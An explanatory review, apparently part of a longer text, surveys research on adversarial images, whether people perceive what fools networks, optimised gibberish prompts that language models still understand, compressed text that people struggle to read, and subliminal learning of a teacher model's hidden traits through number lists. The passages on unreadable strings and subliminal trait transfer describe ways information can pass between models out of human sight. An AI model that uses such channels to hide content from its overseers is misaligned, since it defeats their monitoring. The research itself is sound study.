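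### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) tested whether people can predict how networks label adversarial images. They told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers, then asked them to guess its answers. About 1,800 people took part online, in eight experiments that used five published sets of adversarial images. The images' creators had designed them to fool networks, without considering human vision.

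The first experiments used 48 of the patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved. People saw each image with two labels, the network's own and a random one from the other images, and chose the network's label 74% of the time. They could have done this just by noticing that, for example, a yellow-orange blob is the colour of a bagel and not of a pinwheel. Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random label with the network's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". People still preferred the first choice, though less often.

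In a harder version, people chose from all 48 labels. Another group chose from the same labels but was asked only "What is this?", with no mention of a machine. The two groups agreed with the network about equally often, so the result did not depend on people trying to guess the machine's answer.

In the remaining experiments, people matched labels to pictures that looked like television static, and guessed which wrong digit a network had assigned to an altered handwritten digit. They also guessed a network's labels for photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and for computer-drawn objects whose surface texture misled the network from several angles. In every experiment, most people did better than chance.

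Zhou and Firestone did not test pictures like the panda, and doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in it. They attributed this to the limits of the eye, which cannot register such small differences in brightness, rather than to how people recognise objects.

### Looking like a bagel and looking like it is a bagel

Zhou and Firestone explain why the network's answers seem strange by pointing out that people easily distinguish between what something looks like and what it appears to be. A cloud can look like a dog without looking like it is a dog. Similarly, the yellow-orange blob looks more like a bagel than a roof, but it doesn't look like it is a bagel. A standard classifier can't express this difference because it has to pick the best label on its list.

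The conversion from scores to percentages hides the difference as well. Suppose "bagel" gets a score of 15 and each of the other 999 labels gets 5. The softmax formula gives "bagel" e¹⁵/(e¹⁵ + 999 × e⁵), or about 96%. If every score were 100 points lower, the result would still be 96%. The percentage depends only on how far the score for "bagel" is above the other scores, so a picture that slightly resembles a bagel and resembles nothing else can get the same confidence as a photograph of a bagel.

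This distinction makes many of the nonsense images less puzzling. "Bagel" is a sensible answer to "which of these labels fits best?" and is absurd only if read as a claim that the picture contains a bagel. The distinction helps much less with the panda, which to people neither resembles a gibbon nor appears to be one.

### How much agreement there was

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people agreed with the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected that this measure doesn't show how weak the agreement was. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person guessing at random would match the network on one image on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it on two or more, and half of those who matched it on exactly one. By that rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would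 count as agreeing with the network.

Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of images that a person labeled the same way as the network. The table compares the two measures.

| Images and choice | People above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned images, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterned images, network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
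| Patterned images, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterned images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Static, eight images to choose from | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine choices | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Textured objects, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

Both measures are correct. Together they show that the ability to predict the network was widespread but limited. In the two experiments with 48 labels, people agreed with the network about five times as often as they would have by guessing, but they still disagreed with it on nine images out of ten. None of the 335 people in those experiments agreed with it on even half of the images.

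The agreement also varied from image to image. When people guessed the network's answer from 48 labels, they did no better than chance on 21 of the 48 images. They did best on a few that clearly showed the object the network named, such as a chain-link fence. For three quarters of the images, people's most common choice was not the network's label.

### Changing the answers and the images

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were ruling out labels by colour or shape and guessing among the rest. They tested this by offering people four labels for each of ten patterned images. The network labelled one image, a glowing orange curve, "volcano". The other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could also involve a glowing orange shape. With alternatives this similar, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. With random alternatives,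 they chose it 49.8% of the time.

The network had classified all ten images with over 99% confidence, although its list of 1,000 labels included the same rivals. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that the images contain enough for a network to settle on one label, but only enough for a person to narrow down the options. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because an algorithm had kept changing each image until the network was confident, and nobody had done the same for a human viewer. The researchers also chose rival labels that seemed to fit the image.

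The choice of image mattered just as much. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each label, so Dujmović and colleagues asked one group of people which of the five looked most and least like the object. A second group did far better than chance on the best images and worse than chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. People did no better than guessing on static-like images that had fooled a network trained on digits. They also failed on new static images that Dujmović and colleagues made to fool ImageNet networks, and none of them produced agreement clearly above chance.

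Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labeled the same way. When the options included close alternatives to that label, people chose it slightly less often than chance. This result counts against the idea that images fool many networks because they contain patterns any good visual system would notice, since people should then find the networks' label easier to choose. People agreed with one another more than with the networks, which suggests that they saw something in the images, but not what the networks responded to.

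These results are also evidence against weak eyesight as the main reason people miss what the network responds to. The same algorithm produced some images that people could decipher and others that they could not, and there is no obvious reason why only the indecipherable ones would depend on details too fine to see. Dujmović and colleagues add that some attacks change an object's colour or pose, which people can see.

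People still show a modest ability to predict the network's answer when the image shares an obvious colour, shape or texture with the object the network names but not with the other options. In these cases they can usually also see a reason for the answer. The published version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* draws a stronger conclusion. It calls human intuition a reliable source of information about how machines will classify images, and infers at least some meaningful similarity between the features that people and machines prioritise, or can prioritise.

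### Small perturbations seen for a fraction of a second

The perturbations that started the debate are much subtler than orange curves and static. Elsayed and colleagues tested whether these subtler changes could affect people's answers. They showed pictures so briefly that people made mistakes even on unaltered ones. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black and white patterns to interrupt further processing. They then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

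Elsayed and colleagues designed perturbations to fool ten networks at once. They gave each network an extra first layer that blurred the edges of the picture, as the eye does, so that the attack could not rely on detail that people would miss. The perturbations changed each pixel value by 32 of the 255 steps, roughly thirty times the change in the panda image. People could see the changes, but with enough time they still recognised the animal.

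A visible perturbation might cause errors simply by making the picture worse. Elsayed and colleagues used two controls to check this.

1. They turned the perturbation upside down before adding it. This kept its strength and texture but destroyed its fit with the picture, and it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more mistakes with the upright perturbation than with the inverted one, although for spiders and snakes the difference was only on the edge of statistical significance.
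2. They used pictures for which both buttons were wrong. An aeroplane, for example, might carry a perturbation towards "dog" while the buttons offered only "cat" and "dog". People chose the label the attack aimed at more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. A picture that was merely worse would not have favoured either button.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes a brief-viewing experiment with the same numbers of participants and apparently the same data. The upright perturbation raised people's error rate by only 4 to 9 percentage points over the inverted one. The accuracy of the two test networks, which were not used to make the perturbations, fell from at least 85% with the inverted perturbation to at most 17% with the upright one.

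Elsayed and colleagues thought people with unlimited time were not fooled, perhaps because the brain then uses feedback connections that these networks lack. Veerabadran and colleagues found a small remaining effect when 50 people sorted cats from dogs with no time limit. The participants misclassified 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the controls. A perturbation this strong may have hidden details that people needed, such as the shape of an ear.

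### Smaller perturbations with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues therefore reduced the perturbations to between 2 and 16 of the 255 steps and removed the time limit. At these sizes, the visible object would normally determine everyone's answer, so the researchers showed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a member of a particular class. Both versions showed the same object, so only the perturbations could favour one over the other. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments.

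| The two versions | The question | Choices in the expected direction, above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A cat, perturbed to look more or less like a cat to networks | Which is more cat-like? | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat", with the perturbation upright or mirrored | Which is more cat-like? | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object, perturbed towards "cat" or towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? Or more truck-like? | 5 to 7 points |

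The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, averaged over all perturbation sizes and over several classes besides cats.

The experiments make up for one another's weaknesses. In the first, people might have preferred the sharper picture. In the second, the upright perturbation distorted the picture more visibly than the mirrored one, although a further test suggested that people were not choosing by distortion. The third rules out both explanations, because people chose differently between the same two pictures when the question changed. However, its questions can sound like nonsense, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

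Even a change of 2 steps had a measurable effect. In the third experiment, people chose the expected picture 52% of the time at that size, and a network that had not been used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. If people guess whenever the perturbation doesn't affect them, it determined about 4% of their choices and, by the same reasoning, about 71% of the network's. An effect this small is hard to detect in one person, because distinguishing 52% from 50% with any confidence takes about 2,500 choices. Veerabadran and colleagues found it by combining the choices of hundreds of people.

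This is good evidence that perturbations can sway people. It also suggests that perturbations contain more than the quirks of particular networks, since those quirks alone should not push people towards the intended class. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images.

The experiments also compared two network designs. A convolutional network builds up from small neighbourhoods of a picture, while a self-attention network relates distant parts directly. People found the self-attention network's perturbations more convincing. Those perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people tended to prefer pictures with stronger edges in the perturbation. Part of the shared sensitivity may therefore be to outlines, which people use anyway, rather than to patterns alien to them. The experiments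 do not show that people respond to everything in the perturbation that affects the network, and the difference in strength suggests that they do not.

### How the choice of test can hide sensitivity

If Veerabadran and colleagues had only asked people to name the object in each picture, they would have found almost no effect. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, argue that many comparisons between people and machines make this mistake. We can inspect a machine's answer, but people often know more than they can report, so a test that relies on their descriptions will underestimate what they perceive.

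Their example is speech. Earlier researchers had put spoken commands through a program that removed whatever a speech-recognition system did not need. The system still transcribed the commands, but people heard noise, and none could write down the words. Lepori and Firestone made similar recordings and set easier tasks, in which each question had two possible answers. Each experiment had 100 participants.

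| Task | Correct (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| Say which of two clips is speech, when one is the other played backwards | 70.6% |
| Say whether a single clip is speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a familiar phrase | 67.6% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum, such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

In a repeat of the third task, people saw the two possible words only after the recording had finished. They were still right 69.8% of the time when they had played the recording only once, so their success did not depend on knowing the options while they listened.

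People had therefore understood part of what the system understood, although a transcription test put their understanding at zero. But a forced choice has the opposite weakness. It can detect a sensitivity so slight that it would never affect what anyone does, which is why the size of an effect matters as much as its existence. (Firestone and Buckner have both drawn wider conclusions about fair comparisons between people and machines.)

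These recordings also differ from the panda in that each began as a real spoken command, which the system transcribed correctly. When people partly understand such a recording, they are recovering a message that is really there. Their success shows that a poor test can make a machine's perception look more alien than it is, but it doesn't show that people can find a reason for a machine's mistake.

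### Objects that appear in the perturbations themselves

A perturbation from a single network usually looks like static, even when magnified. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) suspected that it contains recognisable shapes hidden by noise that differs between networks. For each of 200 photographs, they computed perturbations with 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies per network. They then averaged the 2,700 results for each photograph so that the noise would cancel and any common pattern would remain.

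People saw only the averaged perturbation, with its contrast increased, and picked a label from a list of 20. An answer counted as correct if it matched the class of the original photograph, not the wrong label that the attack produced. People were correct 80.7% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. In one example, a network labeled an attacked photograph of a tree frog "African chameleon", but the averaged perturbation showed the outline of a frog.

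Menn and colleagues explain that the outline is a kind of negative, because the perturbation darkens the bright parts of the frog and brightens the dark parts. This weakens the features that identify a frog. The attack in this test aimed only to make the network wrong, without specifying a label, and reducing the evidence for the correct answer is one way to do that. Perturbing only the area inside the object's outline reduced the average accuracy of four networks from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%, while perturbing only the background left it above 60%.

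People can therefore see a reason for the network's label to change from "frog", but not for the new label to be "chameleon". When Menn and colleagues aimed attacks at a particular label, averaging sometimes revealed features of the new class. For example, a hen perturbed towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest. But these were selected examples of closely related animals, and the 80.7% figure does not apply to them. For very different classes, such as a car and a snake, the networks' perturbations tended to cancel out.

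Menn and colleagues did not ask people to identify anything in the perturbation of a single network. They gave that task to another network, which did no better than guessing on single perturbations and scored 56% on averaged ones. Averaging resembles Buckner's proposal to trust what many models agree on, and here people could recognise most of what the networks agreed on. Averaged perturbations also cut the accuracy of the four test networks to 13.2%, while perturbations from one network cut it only to 63.3%.

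Menn and colleagues suggest that such features partly explain how networks learn from mislabelled pictures. The negative outlines cannot explain this learning when the new labels are random, because a trace of the original class then does not help predict the new label. The explanation would need features of the target class, for which they have much weaker evidence.

### When people misread the images too

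Attacks on robust networks can change what people see. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used adversarial training to build a network that labelled 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly under strong attack, with each pixel value changed by up to 8/255. Three team members then labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network got wrong. Their average accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on these than on the same pictures before the attack.

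Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the original label no longer fit them. Three people and GPT-4 served as judges. A picture counted as valid if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly with any level of confidence. About 39% of the invalid pictures were deceptive, meaning that the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The rest had become too unclear to identify.

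They estimate that people would label 90.46% of all the attacked pictures correctly. This figure assumes that people would make no mistakes on the 7,371 pictures the network got right, which nobody checked. On that assumption, the three people who were tested labeled about 64% of the pictures the network got wrong correctly. All three were researchers from the same team, so they are a poor sample of people in general. CIFAR-10 pictures are also only 32 pixels wide, which makes them hard to recognize even without an attack.

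Still, people were swayed here with no time limit, and they could presumably see a reason for the wrong answer in the deceptive pictures. The kind of network probably matters. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Gaziv and colleagues that perturbations from a robust network fool people more easily. A network that doesn't respond to fragile patterns can be fooled only by changes to sturdier ones, which people are more likely to use.

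However, a robust network does not necessarily classify images as people do, as the title of a 2026 comparison, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, states. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons found people and models to differ systematically, whether or not people had a time limit. It considers the reverse of the usual attack, a large perturbation that leaves the model's label unchanged, and notes that researchers have not yet applied the established methods for measuring human perception to such images.

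### Pictures that people cannot tell apart

At the other extreme, people cannot detect the change at all. *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (Kamberov, 2025) calls two inputs Doppelgängers if a person cannot tell them apart, and shows that for some tasks, no classifier can always give Doppelgängers the same label.

Suppose people cannot distinguish two weights that differ by less than 2%, and someone has to sort weights between 1 and 2 kilograms into "light" and "heavy". Seventy steps of just under 1% lead from the lightest weight to the heaviest, and nobody can feel any single step. But the label has to change somewhere along the way, so two weights that feel identical must get different labels. This is true of any sorting rule, including one a person applies.

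A classifier that separates two indistinguishable inputs has therefore not necessarily made an avoidable mistake. Kamberov's argument shows that some such pair must exist when a series of undetectable steps connects the classes, but not that there must be one near every clear photograph of a panda. The panda example is so surprising because the classifier's answer changes so close to a clear photograph.

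Whether people can tell two pictures apart also depends on the test. Veerabadran and colleagues altered some pairs by only 2 steps. The pictures in these pairs would look identical in most single comparisons, but over thousands of choices people treated them slightly differently.

### Why a weak human bias does not make the network right

People also find the perturbed omelette slightly more cat-like, but this doesn't show that the network is right to call it a cat. They were asked which of two omelettes looked more like a cat, not whether either was a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single pictures, people made relatively few errors, even with perturbations of 16 steps. Someone who notices a faint resemblance to a cat and still answers "omelette" has taken account of both the resemblance and the rest of the picture.

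The fact that a pattern shifts people's choices and the network's in the same direction is also weak evidence of how much weight the pattern deserves. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 that a picture shows an omelette and not a cat, and the attacker adds a pattern that is twice as common in photographs of cats. The odds fall to 500 to 1. To justify 99% confidence in "cat", the pattern would have to be 99,000 times as common in photographs of cats. Some non-robust features may be strong evidence in ordinary photographs, as measurement B was in the invented example, but a bias of 2 percentage points in human choices does not show that they are.

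Even a strong bias would not settle whether adversarial examples are errors, because people and machines can make the same mistake. A straight stick half under water looks bent both to a person and in a photograph, but their agreement is not evidence that the stick is bent. Elsayed and colleagues could call their participants' quick answers errors because people with more time gave the original label. The deceptive pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues found are harder to judge, since people kept giving a label other than the original however long they looked. Judging them requires deciding whether the correct label depends on what the camera photographed or on what the altered picture appears to show.

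## Language models and text that people cannot read

A similar dispute arises over language models, which respond sensibly to some text that people cannot read. A language model is a network that receives text as a series of tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) and predicts the next one. An attacker can change a pixel by 1% but not a token, so researchers search for whole strings that look like gibberish yet make a model answer as it would answer an ordinary sentence.

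The answers are often correct, so these strings are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. They might work because they belong to a code that many models share, because they still contain enough meaningful words, or because they depend on a quirk of one model.

### How the search works

1. The search starts with a string of fixed length, which can be arbitrary tokens or a rough guess in English.
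2. The model computes how probable certain target answers are after that string.
3. The gradient gives an estimate, for each position, of which other tokens would make the targets more probable.
4. The program tries a few hundred of these substitutions, one at a time, and keeps the best.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens accepts about 10⁴⁷ different strings of ten tokens. That is 2.5 billion strings for every possible eight-token answer, so some nonsense string might well produce a given answer by accident. Finding such a string is therefore less informative than testing whether it works on other models and which of its tokens matter.

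### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for strings that would reproduce a model's whole range of answers to an ordinary prompt. They collected 100 answers to each prompt p* and measured its distance from a candidate string p as the average of

log P(a | p*) − log P(a | p),

where a is one of the answers and P(a | p) is the probability that the model gives it after p. The distance is zero if both prompts make every answer equally probable.

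For the prompt "Describe the star formation process", the search found a string that included "bundcules", "cation of stars" and "efect", at a distance of 4.4. GPT-4's guess at the prompt, based only on the 100 answers, was "What leads to the creation of new stars?", at a distance of 16.3. With natural logarithms, a typical answer was about 80 times less probable after the garbled string than after the original prompt, and 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. The string had an advantage in this comparison because the search had adjusted it to fit the answers.

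The string also kept the English word "stars" from GPT-4's guess, where the search started. Searches that started from GPT-4's guess produced strings closer to the original than the guess itself for 92% of prompts, compared with 54% for searches that started from arbitrary tokens.

Melamed and colleagues then gave 100 strings made for Vicuna-7B to other models, and GPT-4 rated the answers. Vicuna-7B got the top rating on 71 strings, Gemini Pro on 75, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. Strings that worked only because of quirks in Vicuna's weights should work best on Vicuna, so these strings must contain something that other models can use. But all 100 had started as English, and a model that reads misspelled English well could understand many of them without any hidden code.

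### Which tokens do the work

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) made 208 ten-token strings that each caused the model Pythia-6.9B to produce exactly the same continuation as a passage of ordinary text. They then deleted and replaced tokens to see when the continuation changed.

The researchers could shorten 73% of the strings without changing the model's output, by an average of 2.6 tokens. They could almost never remove or replace the last token, which usually led naturally into the continuation. One string contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended with "they", and the model continued with "attack the body's own tissues". Other tokens worked as loose keywords. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in another string, the model wrote about the largest city in Canada instead of the largest city in Arizona.

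People can see a reason for these responses in the keywords, much as they can in the red stitching on the "baseball". Shuffling every token except the last almost always destroyed the continuation, so the order of the apparent gibberish mattered too.

Ordinary prompts gave similar results in the same tests. On average, Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete 61% of the tokens in these prompts without changing what the model wrote next. *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, a 2025 study of worked examples in prompts, found that cutting clear examples down to seeming gibberish can improve a model's performance. Part of the unreadable strings' success therefore comes from how models read normal text, which often contains more words than the models need.

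Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* that machine-made strings use rarer tokens than ordinary prompts. A simple classifier could also tell the two apart from the model's internal activity, even when the model responded to them similarly.

### Strings that retrieve facts

Some machine-made strings get more correct answers from language models than clear human wording does. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, had models complete facts, such as which continent a place belongs to. Putting "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" after the place's name produced more correct answers than "belongs to the continent of". Across all the kinds of fact they tested, OPT-1.3b was right 28.8% of the time with human wording and 46.1% with machine-made strings.

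The search had up to 1,000 known facts of each kind to learn from, so a string could also convey which answers were common. "Antarctica" may do this in the example. On a similar set of facts, always giving the commonest answer would score 26.9%, according to Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*

Kervadec and colleagues found that human and machine-made prompts activated largely different units in the model. The units typical of machine-made prompts often responded to fragments of computer code or unusual symbols. Many of the same units were active across different kinds of fact, which led the researchers to doubt that each machine-made prompt was merely a "happy accident". The search for these prompts almost always failed on untrained copies of the network, so they depend on something the model learned,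 although a prompt that retrieves real knowledge can still be specific to that model.

The transfer results suggest that many unreadable strings are specific to the model they were made for. Strings that Rakotonirina and colleagues made for T5-large retrieved 42.0% of facts from that model but only 20.8% from BERT-base, while strings made for BERT-base retrieved 50.1% from it. They then used BERT to propose substitutions and T5 to choose among them. The new strings retrieved 41.1% from BERT and 44.5% from T5, and did better on average across 15 models than strings made for either model alone.

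This resembles triangulation between models. Real English words made up 86% of the tokens in strings made using BERT and T5 together, compared with 82% for BERT alone and 72% for T5 alone. Other pairings of models did not always increase the share of real words.

### Scrambled sentences

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, make the strongest claim for a shared code. They shuffled the words of a sentence, inserted exclamation marks, and then searched for substitutions that made two models more likely to translate the result back into the original. The final version of a sentence about a girl who had collected starfish still contained "collected", "starfish" and the relevant numbers, among bits of code and unrelated words.

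They tested these strings on questions about invented facts, which models could not have memorised, and on 100 simple arithmetic problems. The table shows average accuracy for five models that were not used in the search.

| | Original text | Shuffled words and symbols | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Arithmetic | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The shuffled text contained all the original words, so leftover words alone cannot explain the improvement. The search may have restored some of the order or added useful hints. Whatever it added helped models with different designs, which is evidence for patterns that several models can use. But the strings worked much less well when Duan and colleagues excluded the original words from the search, so any shared patterns depended heavily on ordinary language.

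They also trained three models on 1,000 instructions in this scrambled form, paired with normal answers. In a standard comparison of chat responses, these models won 47% to 52% of the time against models trained on readable instructions. The normal answers may account for much of this success, since models trained without any instructions also did fairly well on a separate set of tests. The models trained on scrambled instructions did 2 to 12 percentage points better than those models on the same tests.

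### Current models and compressed text

Recent models can, without any search, write text that people find hard to read. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to compress long documents without keeping them readable. The models mixed abbreviations, emojis, arrows and words from several languages. University students answered questions about the compressed documents less accurately than questions about the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate.

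Other models could often read the compressed text. On one set of four-option questions, six models scored 93% to 97% with the original documents, 89% to 94% with text compressed by GPT-5.4, and 69% to 77% with text compressed by Kimi. The lower scores on Kimi's text are more likely due to lost or obscured content than to a private shorthand, because Kimi itself scored lowest of the six on that text.

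This is good evidence for a shared code, but most of that code came from people. The arrows, abbreviations and foreign words have public meanings, and a patient reader who knew the languages could probably decipher much of the text. The students' difficulty shows that the text is hard to read, but not that it contains patterns people cannot perceive.

### Traits hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, a model learns something that has no visible connection to its training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). In one case, they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a student model on the numbers. The student sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal, although no cat appeared in the data.

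An invented model with two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. Its preference for cats is u, its tendency to write large numbers is u + v, and both weights start at 0. Someone creates a teacher by raising u to 1, which also raises the tendency to write large numbers to 1. A student with the same design and starting weights then trains only to match that tendency. Both weights affect the tendency equally, so training raises each to 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's preference for cats, although it trained only on numbers.

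A second student, whose numbers depend on v and a third weight, w, instead of u, can learn to write the same numbers without changing its preference for cats. Only the first student is built in a way that connects those numbers with cats.

The argument extends to larger networks. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J be the matrix showing how much each weight affects each output. If the student starts from the same weights and minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step and Δ is a positive multiple of ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative, so the step cannot point away from the teacher's change.

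### How similar the models must be

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a shared starting point is necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between the models OLMo and Qwen in either direction. For instance, Qwen named cats 2.0% of the time before training on numbers from an OLMo model that favored cats, and 1.2% of the time afterward.

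In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker. They counted the runs in which a student gave the chosen animal a higher probability than any control student did. The control students' numbers came from a teacher without the preference.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
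|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

All four shares were well above chance. A shared starting point therefore helps a great deal but is not necessary, at least in these small models. For Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

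Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with randomly drawn ones, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, this kept 40% to 92% of the transfer between identical models. A person could count those frequencies but could not tell that they indicated a preference for a particular animal. In OLMo, the frequencies kept only 5% to 36% of the transfer, so most of it depended on something else in the numbers.

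### Information about the world and information about a model

The cat-loving teacher's numbers contain a trace of how someone changed the teacher, but no information about cats. *Beyond Owls* (2026) gives a clearer case, in which a teacher learned to imitate a small random network that turned four input numbers into four outputs. After training on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, a student with the same base model could account for 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. The student had learned real information about an arbitrary rule without learning anything about the subjects of the answers.

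In the relabelling experiments with images, the second network also recovered some of what the first had learned, as Wallace objected. But that information was about the world, because it helped the second network classify new photographs.

Whether information is about the world does not depend on which models can read it. Suppose a teacher model had learned accurate weather records instead of a preference for cats, and a student with the same starting weights could learn some of those records from the teacher's numbers, but no other model could. The numbers would carry information about the weather, even though only a similar model could read it. Some image perturbations that do not transfer between models could also carry information about the world.

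## The standards by which a response counts as an error

When a network labels a perturbed photograph of a cat "dog", it may be responding to a pattern that really is typical of dog photographs. Whether "dog" is an error depends on what the answer should match. Computer scientists and philosophers use several standards, often without stating which, and "dog" is an error by some of them but not by others.

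| The answer should match | Is "dog" an error? |
|---|---|
| What the picture depicts | Yes. The camera photographed a cat. |
| What people would call it | Yes. They still call it a cat. |
| What the training data make probable | Unclear. The visible shape predicts "cat", the non-robust features predict "dog", and ordinary photographs hardly ever combine them. |
| What the network's internal states have the function of indicating | It depends on whether the state behind the answer is about dogs or only about patterns that go with the label "dog". |

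### Why the calculation alone cannot identify an error

The calculation that produces adversarial examples can also produce correct answers. Researchers use it to find counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to an input that would have led to a different decision. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes a woman whose bank uses a program that refuses her a loan. The explanation might be that she would have got it with €5,000 more in salary and one fewer outstanding loan. She might also get it by falsely claiming to have two more pets, which would be an adversarial example.

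Suppose the program adds up the salary in thousands of euros, subtracts 5 for each loan, adds 5 for each pet, and lends to anyone who scores at least 40. A woman with a salary of €30,000, one loan and one pet scores 30. She would score 40 if she had a salary of €35,000 and no loan, or if she listed two more pets that don't exist. If she can afford the loan only with the higher salary, the program is right to approve the first application and wrong to approve the second, but no one could tell this from the scores, which are the same.

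Both searches look for an altered input x′ that makes

d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y)

as small as possible. The first term is the distance between the original and the altered input, and the second is the distance between the program's answer and the desired answer y. The number λ (lambda) sets the balance between them. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, concluded that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. In their view the difference lies in meaning, because people understand a change in salary but not a change in thousands of pixel values.

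Freiesleben replies by imagining a classifier that is right about every picture that has a correct label. The search can still find the smallest change that makes this classifier answer "9" instead of "3", but the altered picture really is a 9. This classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two cannot be the same. Freiesleben therefore defines an adversarial example as a nearby input that the classifier labels differently from the original, and incorrectly.

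This argument works because it uses the correct label, which is not in the formula. Browne and Swift are still right that the search alone does not distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identified conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent. That is compatible with Freiesleben's distinction, since two methods can find the same altered input whether or not the program's answer to it is correct.

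Freiesleben also requires a counterfactual to be the nearest input with a different answer, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. If the bank told the woman that a man with a higher salary would have got the loan, she might conclude that her sex had counted against her, even if only the salary mattered.

A perturbed image of a cat can meet both definitions. When it does, it shows that the network would have answered "dog" if the pixels had differed in this way. This accurately explains the network's behaviour, even though "dog" is the wrong label for the animal.

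### The old label and the true label

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found three definitions of a successful attack in the literature. Let h be the classifier's answer, c the truth, x the original input and x′ the altered one.

- Prediction change: h(x′) differs from h(x), the classifier's earlier answer.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) differs from c(x), the truth about the original.
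- Error region: h(x′) differs from c(x′), the truth about the altered input.

Suppose a courier accepts parcels of up to 2 kilograms, and someone adds 20 grams to a parcel that weighs 1.99 kilograms. A perfect classifier changes its answer from "accept" to "reject". The attack counts as a success under the first two definitions, even though the classifier is right both times. It correctly counts as a failure only under the error-region definition, which Diochnos and colleagues recommend for general use.

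The definitions agree if the classifier was right about the original and the change is too small to alter the correct label. Experiments on pictures usually have to assume that the correct label stays the same. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that researchers can rarely measure the error region, because they usually have no labels for the altered inputs. The assumption is safe for a picture of a cat with an invisible perturbation, but it fails for the attacked pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid because the original label no longer fit.

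### What a picture depicts and what people call it

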